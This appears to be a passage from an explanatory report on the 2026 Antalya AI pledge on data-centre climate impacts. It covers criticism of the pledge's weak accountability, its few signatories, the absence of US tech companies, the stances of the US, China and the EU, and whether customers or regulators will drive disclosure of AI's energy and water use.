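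WRI identified this weakness before the launch. In *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (27 October 2026), WRI's chief data and AI officer, Evan Tachovsky, says that the pledge "sets the right direction of travel" but lacks the means to make countries and companies follow it. He also objects that it includes no commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centres and no safeguards on water and air quality. The pledge therefore does little to address the pollution complaints of people living near the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi.

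Tachovsky wanted governments to require full disclosure from companies, including their energy and water use, and to make them pay for their own grid upgrades. He thought leading signatories could go further than the text without waiting for a new one, and saw the COP32 review as a chance to add real accountability. The review could do so only if the signatories agreed to stricter terms than those they had signed.

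### Who signed

Only nine of the 90 endorsements made by the launch came from countries, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the most significant user of AI among them, and the article describes the rest as small countries. Other endorsers included private companies, think tanks and campaign groups. The Chinese company Alibaba was the only big technology firm.

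Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but pointed to its new target for the carbon intensity of its electricity and its aim of net-zero emissions by 2040. Google, Microsoft, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia did not respond to a news outlet's requests for comment, which does not mean they refused to sign. The ITU said it was talking to major technology companies and would keep the pledge open until COP32.

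The pledge's terms still don't easily explain the companies' absence. Google's goal of using carbon-free power around the clock by 2030 goes far beyond the power clause, and all four large operators already publish more environmental data than the reporting clause calls for. Lack of notice doesn't explain it either, because Turkey had publicised the pledge for weeks, whereas Guterres's call had surprised the industry.

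One possible reason is that Microsoft and Meta were reconsidering some of their own climate goals and did not want another public promise to defend. Another is that American companies saw a political risk in joining a UN climate effort that their government had rejected. None of the companies has confirmed either explanation.

Companies have joined looser groups, such as the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU set up for dialogue and joint projects at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. The Antalya pledge started with almost the same number of supporters and one fewer country, so the ITU had barely widened its support in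 21 months.

The Antalya pledge has had a weak start, with nine countries signing it so far. The ITU says that 82 countries and nearly 1,800 companies and organisations endorsed an earlier declaration, the Declaration on Green Digital Action, at the 2024 climate conference, COP29. That declaration covered digital technology in general, which may have made it easier to support. The Antalya pledge also has another year to collect signatures, so the comparison is an early one.

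### The United States, China and the European Union

The US government does not appear to have answered Guterres. President Trump has withdrawn the country from the UN climate process, and it skipped the annual talks in 2026 for the second year running. He favours both rapid AI growth and fossil fuels, so he opposes the thinking behind the 2030 request even if he has never addressed it. At the 2025 Paris summit, the United States also declined to sign a statement that made sustainable AI a priority. Climate Action reports that 61 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed it, but Britain did not.

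The absence of the US government and big US technology companies from the pledge matters because data centres in the United States use more electricity than those in any other country. A separate report published on the day of the Antalya launch found that the country's more than 400 hyperscale (very large) data centres emit roughly as much carbon dioxide as Denmark.

China's position is more mixed. Its government apparently did not sign, if South Korea was the only one of the nine signatory countries that wasn't small. Alibaba did sign, so a Chinese company has gone further in public than its American rivals. Several Chinese state-owned companies also support L.1801. But Alibaba's signature does not commit it to publish its footprint or stop using coal power, and China does not require data-centre operators to publish anything.

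Deng (2026) reports in *COP31 draft sidesteps fossil fuels as climate finance divides persist* that Chinese experts at COP31 emphasised their country's part in making clean energy cheaper and warned against "green trade protectionism". Their remarks concern the talks as a whole, not AI. They fit a policy that makes Guterres's request for renewable power easier to meet, through cheap solar panels and batteries, but does little for disclosure.

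The European Union is the closest of the three to Guterres on disclosure because it already has binding rules, although officials withhold much of the data from the public. At the Antalya conference on 22 November, the EU and other countries refused to endorse the main agreement, the Antalya Pact, because the final draft did not mention fossil fuels. Darragh O'Brien, climate minister of Ireland, which held the EU presidency, called fossil fuels "the key driver of climate change". The conference ended without consensus on the pact.

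The AI pledge was separate from the pact, so the failure of the talks did not affect it. The pledge's main text doesn't mention fossil fuels either. Turkey and the ITU could launch it without every country's agreement. Signing was voluntary, so they had no way to make the countries with the most data centres join.

### Customers or regulators

Boris Gamazaychikov of Sustainable AI Group thinks AI companies' customers will bring about more disclosure than regulators will. Although he had argued for compulsory disclosure with Ebert and colleagues in March, he told Axios in July that he did not expect any regulation soon and that it would "take business to make this happen". Consumer brands, for example, could press the technology companies whose AI they buy. His firm advises companies on AI's environmental impact, so it stands to gain if they take more interest.

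Business customers have a reason to ask AI providers for environmental data. BSR advises companies on sustainability, and its *Environmental Impacts of AI Working Group* describes buyers as unable to see the carbon, energy and resources behind the AI they use. The group wants to bring environmental criteria into purchasing decisions. An emissions estimate based on a customer's bill can be several times as high as one based on the provider's own data, so customers who have to report emissions would benefit from having that data.

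A large buyer can also require disclosure in its contracts, which is quicker than passing a law. Governments are large buyers too, and the pledge's annex mentions public procurement as one way to carry out its commitments. A ministry could, for example, refuse to buy AI services from companies that don't provide energy and water figures.

So far, though, the law has done more than customer pressure to get emissions figures from the developers that disclose least. OpenAI filed its Scope 1 and 2 emissions in November because California required it, and no customer is known to have obtained and published comparable figures. Gamazaychikov was right that regulation would be slow, but customer pressure partly depends on it. Since a court blocked California's Scope 3 rule, American companies have had less need to count the emissions of the AI they buy, and so less reason to ask developers for figures.

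Customers may also settle for too little disclosure. A brand completing its carbon accounts needs one emissions figure for the service it uses, which the provider can supply under a confidentiality agreement. The brand has no particular need to know how much water a data centre takes from a river in August or how much land its power supply occupies. People who live nearby do need that information, but they often have no bargaining power as customers. They can object to a planned data centre before it gets permission, and some of Amazon's shareholders already worry about such opposition. Once the data centre is running, residents have to rely on the owner's goodwill or on a law.
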